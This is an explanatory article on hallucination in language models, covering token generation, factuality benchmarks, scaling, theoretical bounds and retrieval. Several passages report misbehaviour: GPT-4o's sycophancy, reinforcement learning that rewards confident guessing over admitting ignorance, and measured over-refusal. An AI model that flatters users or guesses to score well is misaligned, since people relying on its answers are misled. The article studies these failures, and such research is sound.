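# Targeted fixes for hallucination and other specific failures of language models

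## How language models are trained and how hallucination is measured

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. For example, a summarising tool hallucinates when its summary of a contract includes a clause that the contract lacks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, three times for the birthday of the paper's first author, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

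Developers reduce hallucination in two broad ways. Scale-driven gains come from building larger models and training them on more data with more computing power, which may make false statements rarer along with many other errors. Targeted fixes add something aimed at hallucination in particular, such as a training step, a search tool, a rule for picking words or a new component inside the network. Judging either approach requires knowing how a model produces a sentence and what researchers count when they report that hallucination has fallen.

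### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Transformers process text as tokens, which are short chunks, often a word or part of one. This helps explain some odd errors. For example, a model may receive the word DEEPSEEK as D/EEP/SEE/K rather than as eight separate letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the word contains, it answered 2 or 3 every time.

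The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model. Each layer begins with attention, which lets every position draw on the positions before it. The layer computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token so far, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and converts the results into shares that add up to one. It then mixes in content from the other tokens (their value vectors) according to those shares. In "The capital of Australia is", attention carries information about "capital" and "Australia" to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The numbers that control these operations are the model's weights, or parameters. They also store its parametric knowledge, the facts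 it can recall without looking anything up.

After the last layer the model gives a score z to every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. Suppose that at T = 1 "Canberra" has a probability of 70%, "Sydney" 25% and one other token the remaining 5%. About one reply in four will then name Sydney. At T = 0.5 Sydney's share drops to about 11%, and at temperature 0, where the software always takes the top token, Sydney never appears. Lowering the temperature doesn't help if the wrong city has the highest score. Because temperature can change how often a model gives a wrong answer, testers have to fix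 it before they compare models. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests commercial models, prescribes 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models unless the developer recommends another value. The probabilities describe which text is likely to come next, and no step in this process checks whether that text is true.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

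A language model's weights start as random numbers. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, training software runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights step by step to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Specifically, it minimises the average of −log p, where p is that probability. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. The training text doesn't label sentences as true or false, and Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would make certain kinds of error even if its training text contained none.

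Post-training covers everything after that. In fine-tuning on examples, developers continue the same next-token training on prompts paired with good replies, which turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks the result. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to write a long internal chain of thought before they answer, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company also gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, for instance by disabling the tools needed, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish.

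In reinforcement learning, if a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing, a model that always guesses collects more reward than one that holds back. Reinforcement learning can also make a model's probabilities less accurate. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model's probabilities matched how often it was right, and the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

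### Four places where a fix can go

A developer can change the weights through more training, and most fixes in released models are probably of this kind. A developer can instead leave the weights alone and change the decoding step, which picks a token from the model's probabilities. For example, the developer can lower the temperature, forbid tokens that would break a required format, or shift the scores before sampling.

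Developers can also address failures by changing the system around the model. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator puts before the user's text), search engines and other tools, and any program that checks a reply before the user sees it. These parts are easy to change, but OpenAI judges that system prompts have less effect on a model's output than post-training does. After sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree, surfaced as a problem in GPT-4o in 2025, the company withdrew the latest version and edited the system prompt of the one still in service. For GPT-5, it trained against the behaviour directly.

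*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 *Nature* version of the work by Kalai and colleagues, tests a very simple checking program. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do not, the system abstains (declines to answer). For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut the error rate from about 28% to 9%, but it also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell in the other three models tested as well, so a company that ranks its systems by accuracy alone would have rejected the fix.

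The last place to make a fix is the architecture, the layout of layers and attention. Pretraining fits the weights to that layout, so a developer who wants a different form of attention often has to build it in before pretraining and pay for the whole run. Some architectural changes count as post-training fixes because developers can add them to a finished model, usually with extra training so that the old weights adapt to the new part.

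### False about the world, or unsupported by a document

The definition of hallucination covers both claims that are false about the world and claims that lack support in a document the user supplied. If a model summarises a news article and adds a politician's correct year of birth, which the article never gives, the added claim is true but unsupported. If the article has the year wrong and the summary repeats it, the claim is supported but false. Kalai and colleagues draw a slightly different distinction, between "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and "extrinsic" ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. A search tool that supplies good documents can provide facts the model lacks, but the model may still misreport what the documents contain, so a test of one failure is poor evidence about the other.

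### Right, wrong and abstained

When a question has one right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain. Accuracy, the error rate, and the abstention rate are the shares of all questions with each of these outcomes, so they add up to 100%.

The standard test of this kind is SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Human trainers wrote each question to have a single answer that will not change over time, and gave a web page as evidence. A second trainer answered each question independently, and it stayed in the set only if the two answers matched. The trainers also ran four OpenAI models on each question and kept it only if at least one got it wrong, so a model's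 error rate on SimpleQA is a poor guide to its error rate in ordinary use, where most questions are easier.

A language model grades each reply by comparing it with the reference answer. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if it is hedged, as when a reply names the wrong footballer and adds "I am not totally sure". A third trainer answered a sample of 1,000 questions, and the disagreements suggested that about 3% of the dataset was faulty. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later removed wrong labels and near-duplicates to produce *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 questions. Small differences between strong models' scores on the original set may therefore reflect its faults.

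OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025), which accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, uses SimpleQA to compare two small reasoning models without web search. The first three rows of the table below are OpenAI's figures, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| Measure | Calculation | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right / all | 22% | 24% |
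| Error rate | wrong / all | 26% | 75% |
| Abstention rate | abstained / all | 52% | 1% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong / (wrong + abstained) | 33% | 99% |
| Correct given attempted | right / (right + wrong) | 46% | 24% |
| Correct minus wrong | in percentage points | −4 | −51 |

The hallucination rate here follows Artificial Analysis's definition, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. The rate is 33% (26 out of 78) for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% (75 out of 76) for o4-mini. The older o4-mini is two points more accurate but does much worse on every measure that separates wrong answers from abstentions. Readers may confuse the terms, because OpenAI's post and system card use "hallucination rate" for what the table calls the error rate, which is 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75% for o4-mini.

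The small accuracy lead of the older model, o4-mini, came from guessing rather than from knowing more. The *Nature* article reports a second run of both models, in which GPT-5-mini (its name for gpt-5-thinking-mini) scored 16.0% and o4-mini scored 20.6%. Both models were then told that abstaining would earn nothing and that they should always give a best guess. GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini barely changed, at 20.2%.

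The same experiment shows how much a hallucination rate depends on instructions. When GPT-5-mini had to guess, its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7% and its hallucination rate from 25% to 98%, with no change in its weights. The experiment also gives a rough measure of over-refusal, which means abstaining on questions the model could have answered correctly. The extra answers covered about 62% of the questions but raised accuracy by only 5.8 points. If the results on the questions it had already answered stayed the same, about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so most of its abstentions had avoided an error.

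### What a wrong answer should cost

"Correct minus wrong" penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. Wei and colleagues propose a general version that gives one point for a right answer, zero for an abstention, and a penalty of p points for a wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is q, an answer earns q − (1 − q)p on average, so answering beats abstaining only when q is greater than p / (1 + p). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. With a penalty of 9, gpt-5-thinking-mini would average −2.1 points per question and o4-mini −6.5, so both would score higher by abstaining on every question.

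The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, because a wrong film date does little harm but a wrong drug dose may kill someone. Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state the penalty in each question so that a model can adjust its caution accordingly. The *Nature* article concedes that real users rarely state a penalty, which weakens this idea.

Many researchers prefer a single number without a penalty, the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and "correct given attempted". By this measure gpt-5-thinking-mini scores about 30% and o4-mini 24%. Wei and colleagues point out that the F-score still encourages guessing. Answering a question instead of leaving it blank raises the score on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current score. A model at 30% can therefore raise its score with guesses that are wrong five times out of six.

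### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test that most comparisons of commercial models now rely on. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering, and science, engineering and mathematics. A GPT-5-based agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to "Which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" The agent also filtered the questions for difficulty by testing them on models from several laboratories. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions phrased by GPT-5 may favour related models.

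AA-Omniscience gives the model no documents or tools, so it tests only parametric knowledge. Unlike SimpleQA, it includes an instruction to the model to say when it does not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A grading model sorts each reply into one of four classes. For a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that admits uncertainty counts as not attempted.

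With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstained answers, the measures are:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100, for a model that is always wrong, to 100, for one that is always right. A model scores zero if it gives as many right answers as wrong ones, or if it abstains on all 6,000 questions. In November 2025, abstaining on every question would have placed fourth among 36 models. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

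The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model gets right, so a model with 95 right answers, 5 wrong ones and no abstentions has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 5% of its answers are wrong. As accuracy rises, the rate is based on fewer questions. It measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining, so it should be read alongside accuracy.

In October 2026 the firm replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, and renamed the index the Net Score. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. The best score was 4.8 when the original test launched, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 67 for the current leader, but the change of questions does not explain so large an increase, because the new set is harder. The firm runs a different test,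 Harvey LAB-AA, for claims about supplied documents. In that test, judges check legal work against its source files and give no credit to work that contains a material hallucination.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of all the answers a perfectly calibrated model gives with 75% confidence, 75% are correct. Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways on SimpleQA. First, they asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. The models consistently overstated it, though larger models did so less. Second, they put each question to a model 100 times at temperature 1 and used the frequency of the most common answer as a sign of confidence. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model, and the two roughly matched for OpenAI's o1-preview. A model's repeated answers can therefore indicate its reliability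 better than the confidence it states.

A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate often. The *Nature* article notes that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that is always right but always reports 0% confidence has the highest possible error. Calibration becomes useful when a system acts on the reported confidence, for instance by abstaining below a threshold.

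### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A biography or a report contains dozens of claims, some true and some false, so grading the whole text as right or wrong is too crude. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) introduced the method that most later work follows. It splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each against a chosen source. A response's score is the share of its facts that the source supports, and a model's score is the average over the prompts it did not decline. Sentences are too coarse a unit for this check, since ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of those sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

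Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had human annotators check the facts against English Wikipedia. The share of facts that Wikipedia supported was 42.5% for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Scores were much lower for obscure people, and facts late in a text were wrong more often than those near the beginning. Human checking was expensive, at four dollars per biography, so the team also built an automatic version, whose estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores.

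The method rests on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, repeats: support is never debatable, every fact has equal weight, and the source does not contradict itself. Under equal weighting, a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a false criminal conviction. "Supported" also differs from "true". Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's facts labelled unsupported and traced three to annotators' mistakes and one to an inconsistency in Wikipedia. The score measures only precision, so a model can raise it by writing less.

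OpenAI applied the same idea to GPT-5, with its o3 model as the checker. One instance of o3 lists the factual claims in a response, and others look them up on the web in batches of ten and mark each as true, false or unsure. Here, "hallucination rate" means the share of claims that are false. In a related test on ChatGPT conversations, human reviewers agreed with the grading model on 75% of claims. When OpenAI inspected the results, it found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the reviewers. Still, with that much disagreement, a difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is more accurate. OpenAI also reports the share of responses with at least one major error, which can be much higher than the share of false claims. If 2% of claims are false and errors are independent, a biography with 35 claims, about ChatGPT's average in the FActScore study, will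 contain at least one false claim about half the time.

Short questions cannot replace this kind of test. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compared how 16 models answered the same factual questions asked separately and as part of longer requests, using 600 queries in all. The models' answers differed systematically between the two. A model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong in an account of his life. In a long reply, one wrong answer also made another more likely to follow.

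## What larger models and more training do to hallucination

Any fix for hallucination has to be compared with what larger models and more training data achieve without it. Scaling up reliably produces more correct answers, but it does much less to make a model abstain when it doesn't know the answer.

### Larger models recall more facts

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) compares factual recall in 16 open models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Recall rose log-linearly with size, so going from 200 billion to 400 billion parameters adds about as much recall as going from 1 billion to 2 billion. Size accounted for about 79% of the variation between models. Meta's Llama models had better recall than the overall trend for their size, and Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen had worse, but recall rose with size at a similar rate in every family. Better data or training seems to raise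 a family's recall without changing how much it gains from added size.

The trend also held, a little more loosely, across a wider group of 28 models that included mixture-of-experts designs. These designs send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks, so most parameters are not used for any given token. Recall followed the trend when the researchers counted all the parameters, including the unused ones. This suggests that storage space limits recall more than computation per token does.

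*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects estimates from earlier experiments that language models store about 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold roughly 2 to 3.5 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of its pretraining text. By one experiment's estimate, memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1 trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

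### The hallucination rate does not follow size

On AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with size among open models, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 had a better Omniscience Index than other models of its size and some larger ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, was 26%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%.

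The 2026 results show the same split. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a personal blog post from June, quotes AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 28% for GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. On the harder question set introduced in October, Artificial Analysis lists two Gemini 4 models with the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79% of the questions right. Its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong, so its hallucination rate is about 57%.

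These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because the models come from different companies with different data and post-training, and the sizes of most closed models are not public. Newer models also haven't always had more training compute. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in 2025 that OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Still, a spread this wide is hard to explain by parameter count. A very small model can also reach a low hallucination rate by abstaining on most questions, but this is of little use unless it can pass those questions to a search tool.

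Scale does reduce the number of wrong answers, even if the hallucination rate stays where it is. Under Artificial Analysis's definitions,

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

If the hallucination rate stays at 80% while accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, the share of all questions answered wrongly falls from 64% to 32%. GPT-5's figures imply that it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, against about 12% for Fable 5.2 on the harder set. Most of that difference comes from Fable's higher accuracy. A model with Fable's accuracy and GPT-5's hallucination rate of 81% would answer 17% of the questions wrongly.

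Artificial Analysis (2026) now scores accuracy and avoiding hallucination separately in the Intelligence Index, its overall ranking of models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination 5%, so a one-point gain in accuracy raises a model's index score more than a one-point gain in avoiding hallucination.

### Why pretraining leaves errors

Kalai and colleagues explain the errors of base models by comparing writing with the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid. They prove that a calibrated model that rarely wrote anything false would also be good at judging validity. So a calibrated model whose probabilities do not separate true statements from false ones must produce some false ones.

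The proof starts with a set of plausible strings, which it divides into valid strings V and errors E. It assumes that the training text contains only valid strings. The judging task, which the paper calls "Is-It-Valid", draws half its strings from the training distribution and half at random from the errors. The model itself serves as the judge. A string counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For any base model, then,

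err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the model's error rate when it writes, the total probability it gives to strings in E.
- err_iiv is the share of strings it misclassifies in the judging task.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the strings it judges valid and the total probability that those same strings have in the training distribution.

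The bound follows from the two kinds of error the judge can make. If it accepts a false string, the model must have given that string a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will sometimes write it. If it rejects a valid string, the model has given too little probability to something that occurs in the training text. In a calibrated model, though, the total probability of the low-probability strings still matches their share of the training text. The valid strings among them can account for a probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of the total must belong to false strings. The bound includes a factor of 2 because valid and false strings each make up half of the judging task.

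For a model that answers prompts, the ratio becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". It has 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is about 0.5%. If a calibrated model misjudges 10% of birthday statements, it must give a wrong date at least 19.5% of the time.

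Pretraining keeps δ small. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of the strings the model judges valid by a factor s and rescale the rest to match. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals how steeply the training loss changes at s = 1. If δ were large, this simple adjustment would lower the loss, and training would tend to find it. A model that never errs, such as one that always replies "I don't know", must have a large δ, which means that it does not fit the training text well.

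The bound helps to show which errors scale can remove. Some errors occur because the model is too weak to represent the pattern. A trigram model, the standard design of the 1980s, predicts each word from the two before it. It cannot determine whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the relevant pronoun is more than two words back. Given one such sentence about a woman and one about a man, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. A transformer can use the earlier pronoun, so it avoids this error. Reasoning can help in the same way. DeepSeek-V3 failed to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts them reliably by spelling the word out.

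### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays can't be predicted from other facts about a person, so a model can know one only if the training text contains it. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues relate the error rate to the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of prompts answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, N.

The idea comes from an estimate by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them are of species that appear only once in the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of birthdays stated only once in the training text indicates how often a question will concern a birthday the text never stated. A calibrated base model answers such questions about as often as the training text would, and picks the right date about one time in 365. Kalai and colleagues write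 in their introduction that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the data, one should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of them.

The full theorem holds with a probability of at least 99% and includes some corrections:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to prompt c. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion birthday statements and perfect calibration, the corrections subtract about one percentage point, leaving a minimum error rate of 19%. With only a million statements, the minimum drops to about 8%, so the theorem gives a strong bound only for large collections of facts. The paper also describes an algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of about 20% in the billion-statement case, so the bound is close to the best possible.

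Both figures depend on users asking about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and models seldom get it wrong. If users ask about obscure people more often than the text mentions them, the model will make more errors than the singleton rate suggests. Real training text also contains mistakes, which raise the error rate further.

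The singleton rate depends on the data, so adding parameters doesn't change it. More text can lower the rate by repeating facts that had appeared once, but it also brings new facts, many of which will appear only once. A model can therefore keep learning more with scale while many rare facts remain. The theorem covers only base models and assumes they are calibrated. A developer can break that assumption in post-training by teaching the model to abstain on rare facts.

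### Claims that hallucination is unavoidable

Some researchers have argued that no method can eliminate hallucination. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of the singleton result. They note that a language model usually gives every string some positive probability, so it will occasionally produce a false one by chance. That chance could be as small as one in a trillion, so they prove a lower bound on the rate. The bound assumes that the model is calibrated and that the facts follow no pattern, and the analysis leaves out prompts and replies such as "I don't know".

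Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a stronger claim using a method from the theory of computation. They treat a language model as a computer program that turns any input string into an output string, and they represent the truth as a function f that gives the single correct output for every input. The model is trained on a finite but arbitrarily large number of examples of f. It hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

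The proof uses the diagonal argument with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others:

1. List every model in the set under study, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on.
2. List every possible input as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
3. Define f so that f(s₀) differs from the output of h₀ on s₀, f(s₁) differs from the output of h₁ on s₁, and so on down the diagonal.

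Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one input, and a small change to step 3 makes each of them wrong about infinitely many. A list can contain just one model, so the result applies to every computable model, whatever its architecture, size or training data. Xu and colleagues also conclude that a model cannot eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own work.

The argument depends on choosing the truth after seeing the models. It shows that every model errs in some possible world, but real facts, such as birthdays and drug doses, were not chosen to contradict a particular model. The more practical part of the paper concerns tasks that need more computation than a model can do. For example, listing every string of length n in a two-letter alphabet takes about 2ⁿ steps, and even a larger transformer runs out of steps once n is large enough. Xu and colleagues also exempt models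 that use outside knowledge, because a search engine or a database gives them information about f that training examples do not.

Abstention weakens these claims considerably. Under the definition above, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever f has a different answer, but few users would call it one. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they maintain that once it answers any question outside its training data, that answer is wrong in some possible world. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could give the chemical symbol for gold, add 3 and 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be much less useful than a language model.

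Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument but point out, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, that infinitely many wrong answers can still be very rare in practice. In the proof by Xu and colleagues, the model in position k on the list is certain to fail only on inputs from position k onwards. For any fixed pattern of use, the chance that a user types one of those inputs shrinks towards zero as k grows. The theorem is therefore compatible with an error rate too low for anyone to notice, so it cannot explain why current models get birthdays wrong.

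A model that avoids all errors may have to give up some valid output. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, among others, have studied this trade-off, and Kalai and colleagues summarise the work. For broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies an algorithm that sees a stream of examples from an unknown language and must produce valid strings of its own. For some collections of languages, the algorithm cannot succeed if it must eventually stop making errors, but it can if it may keep making them at a rate that falls to zero. Allowing higher error rates lets it succeed on further collections. These results concern idealised languages, but a developer who trains a model to abstain faces a similar choice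 between fewer errors and wider coverage.

### Measuring a fix in training compute

A common unit would help in comparing a targeted fix with scale. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes one called the compute-equivalent gain. It is the ratio C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model and C′ is the estimated training compute needed to match the enhanced model's score without the enhancement. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much as training with five times the compute.

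In one example, a better way of training a program that checks solutions raised a maths score by 8 points. A model with about 200 times the pretraining compute had scored 20 points higher. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

They sorted enhancements into five types. The table gives an example of each, with their estimates.

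| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | WebGPT, which can use a web browser | over 13 on question answering | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 |
| Scaffolding | LATS, a program that has a model try out and revise several approaches | over 10 on coding | none | about 80 |
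| Choosing among solutions | A checker that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on maths | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements had gains above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures describe models up to the GPT-4 generation. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' results without running experiments, and they express little confidence in any single estimate.

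Some of the largest gains came on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Giving a 760-million-parameter model WebGPT's browser and a method for picking the best of several answers improved it more than scaling it to 175 billion parameters would have, with 220 times the compute. InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters also beat GPT-3 with 175 billion. However, Davidson and colleagues warn that a large gain may only mean that extra compute does little for the score. Pretraining text repeats popular misconceptions, so a larger model may learn them better. If scaling has no effect, no amount of compute matches the enhancement, and the gain can't be given a meaningful value.

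Newer estimates concern general ability. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The estimate was about 9 times as much on a set of difficult science questions. Across several maths and science tests and two companies' models, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and this multiplier can fall below 1 if an addition makes a model worse.

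The size of a gain also depends on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the improvement in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as compute grows. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reports that in small experiments, the advantage of a modern transformer rose from 6.3-fold to 26-fold when compute grew 30-fold. A gain measured on a small model may therefore be quite different on a large one, which is a problem for hallucination research because so much of it uses small models.

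Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about tenfold each year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times. It suspects that much of this reduction comes from better data. Comparing this year's model with last year's is therefore a poor way to judge a fix, as nearly everything else about the training may have changed too.

The compute-equivalent gain works reasonably well for additions that help a model find right answers, because more compute also does that. It works badly for training that changes only when a model answers. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 20% and a hallucination rate of 80%, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points of accuracy without changing the hallucination rate. A developer then trains the model to abstain more, which halves its hallucination rate to 40% and leaves its accuracy unchanged. The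 error rate falls from 64% to 32%. To reach 32% by scale alone, the model would need an accuracy of 60%, which would take 10,000 times the compute.

The training has a gain of 10,000 when measured by the error rate but only 1 when measured by accuracy, or about 0.6 if over-refusal lowers accuracy by two points. When measured by the hallucination rate, the gain is undefined, because no increase in compute would match the training's effect on that rate. A single multiplier can therefore make the same fix look hugely effective or harmful, depending on the score used to calculate it. Reporting both accuracy and the error rate, with and without the fix, shows what it did.

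## Retrieval and web search

A larger model gets more facts right, but it still gets rare ones wrong, and it has no information about events after its training data ends. Retrieval addresses both limits by fetching documents and placing them in the model's input, so the model can use facts from the documents instead of relying on its training. This works very well for short questions that a public web page answers, but less well for long replies with citations, because the model also has to represent its sources correctly.

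### How retrieval works

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and developers usually shorten the name to RAG. It has four steps:

1. Software splits a collection of documents into passages, and a neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector. The stored vectors form the index. Lewis and colleagues indexed Wikipedia as 21 million passages of 100 words each.
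2. When a user asks a question, a second encoder turns it into a vector of the same length.
3. A search program fetches the passages whose vectors have the largest dot products with the question's vector. The encoders have learned from pairs of questions and passages, so a passage can match a question without sharing its words.
4. Software adds the passages to the question, and the language model writes an answer from the combined text.

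The original system read each passage separately and combined the results. It gave an answer y to a question x the probability

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The sum runs over the few best-matching passages z. The first factor, p(z | x), is the passage's weight, which a softmax computes from the dot products. The second, p(y | x, z), is the probability that the model writes y after reading the question and that passage. Suppose a search for Australia's capital returns a passage about Canberra with weight 0.7 and one about Sydney with weight 0.3. If the model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.9 after reading the first and 0.4 after reading the second, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Lewis and colleagues also tried a version that computes the sum separately for each token, so that one answer can combine facts from several passages.

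The formula lets developers train the search and the writing together. Training that raises the probability of a correct answer also raises the weight of the passages that make that answer likely, so nobody has to label which passages are relevant. Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the language model this way and kept the passage vectors fixed.

Their system correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The best version of T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model that answered without retrieving documents, reached 36.6%. The retrieval system had only 626 million trainable parameters, so on this test access to a Wikipedia index helped more than having 17 times as many parameters. Many later systems drop the sum and place all the passages in one long input, where attention can combine them.

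### Models that decide when to search

The original design searches once for every question, using the question itself as the query. The search is unnecessary when the model needs no documents, and the design fails when one search depends on the result of another. For example, to find out where a film's director studied, a system may first have to look up who directed the film.

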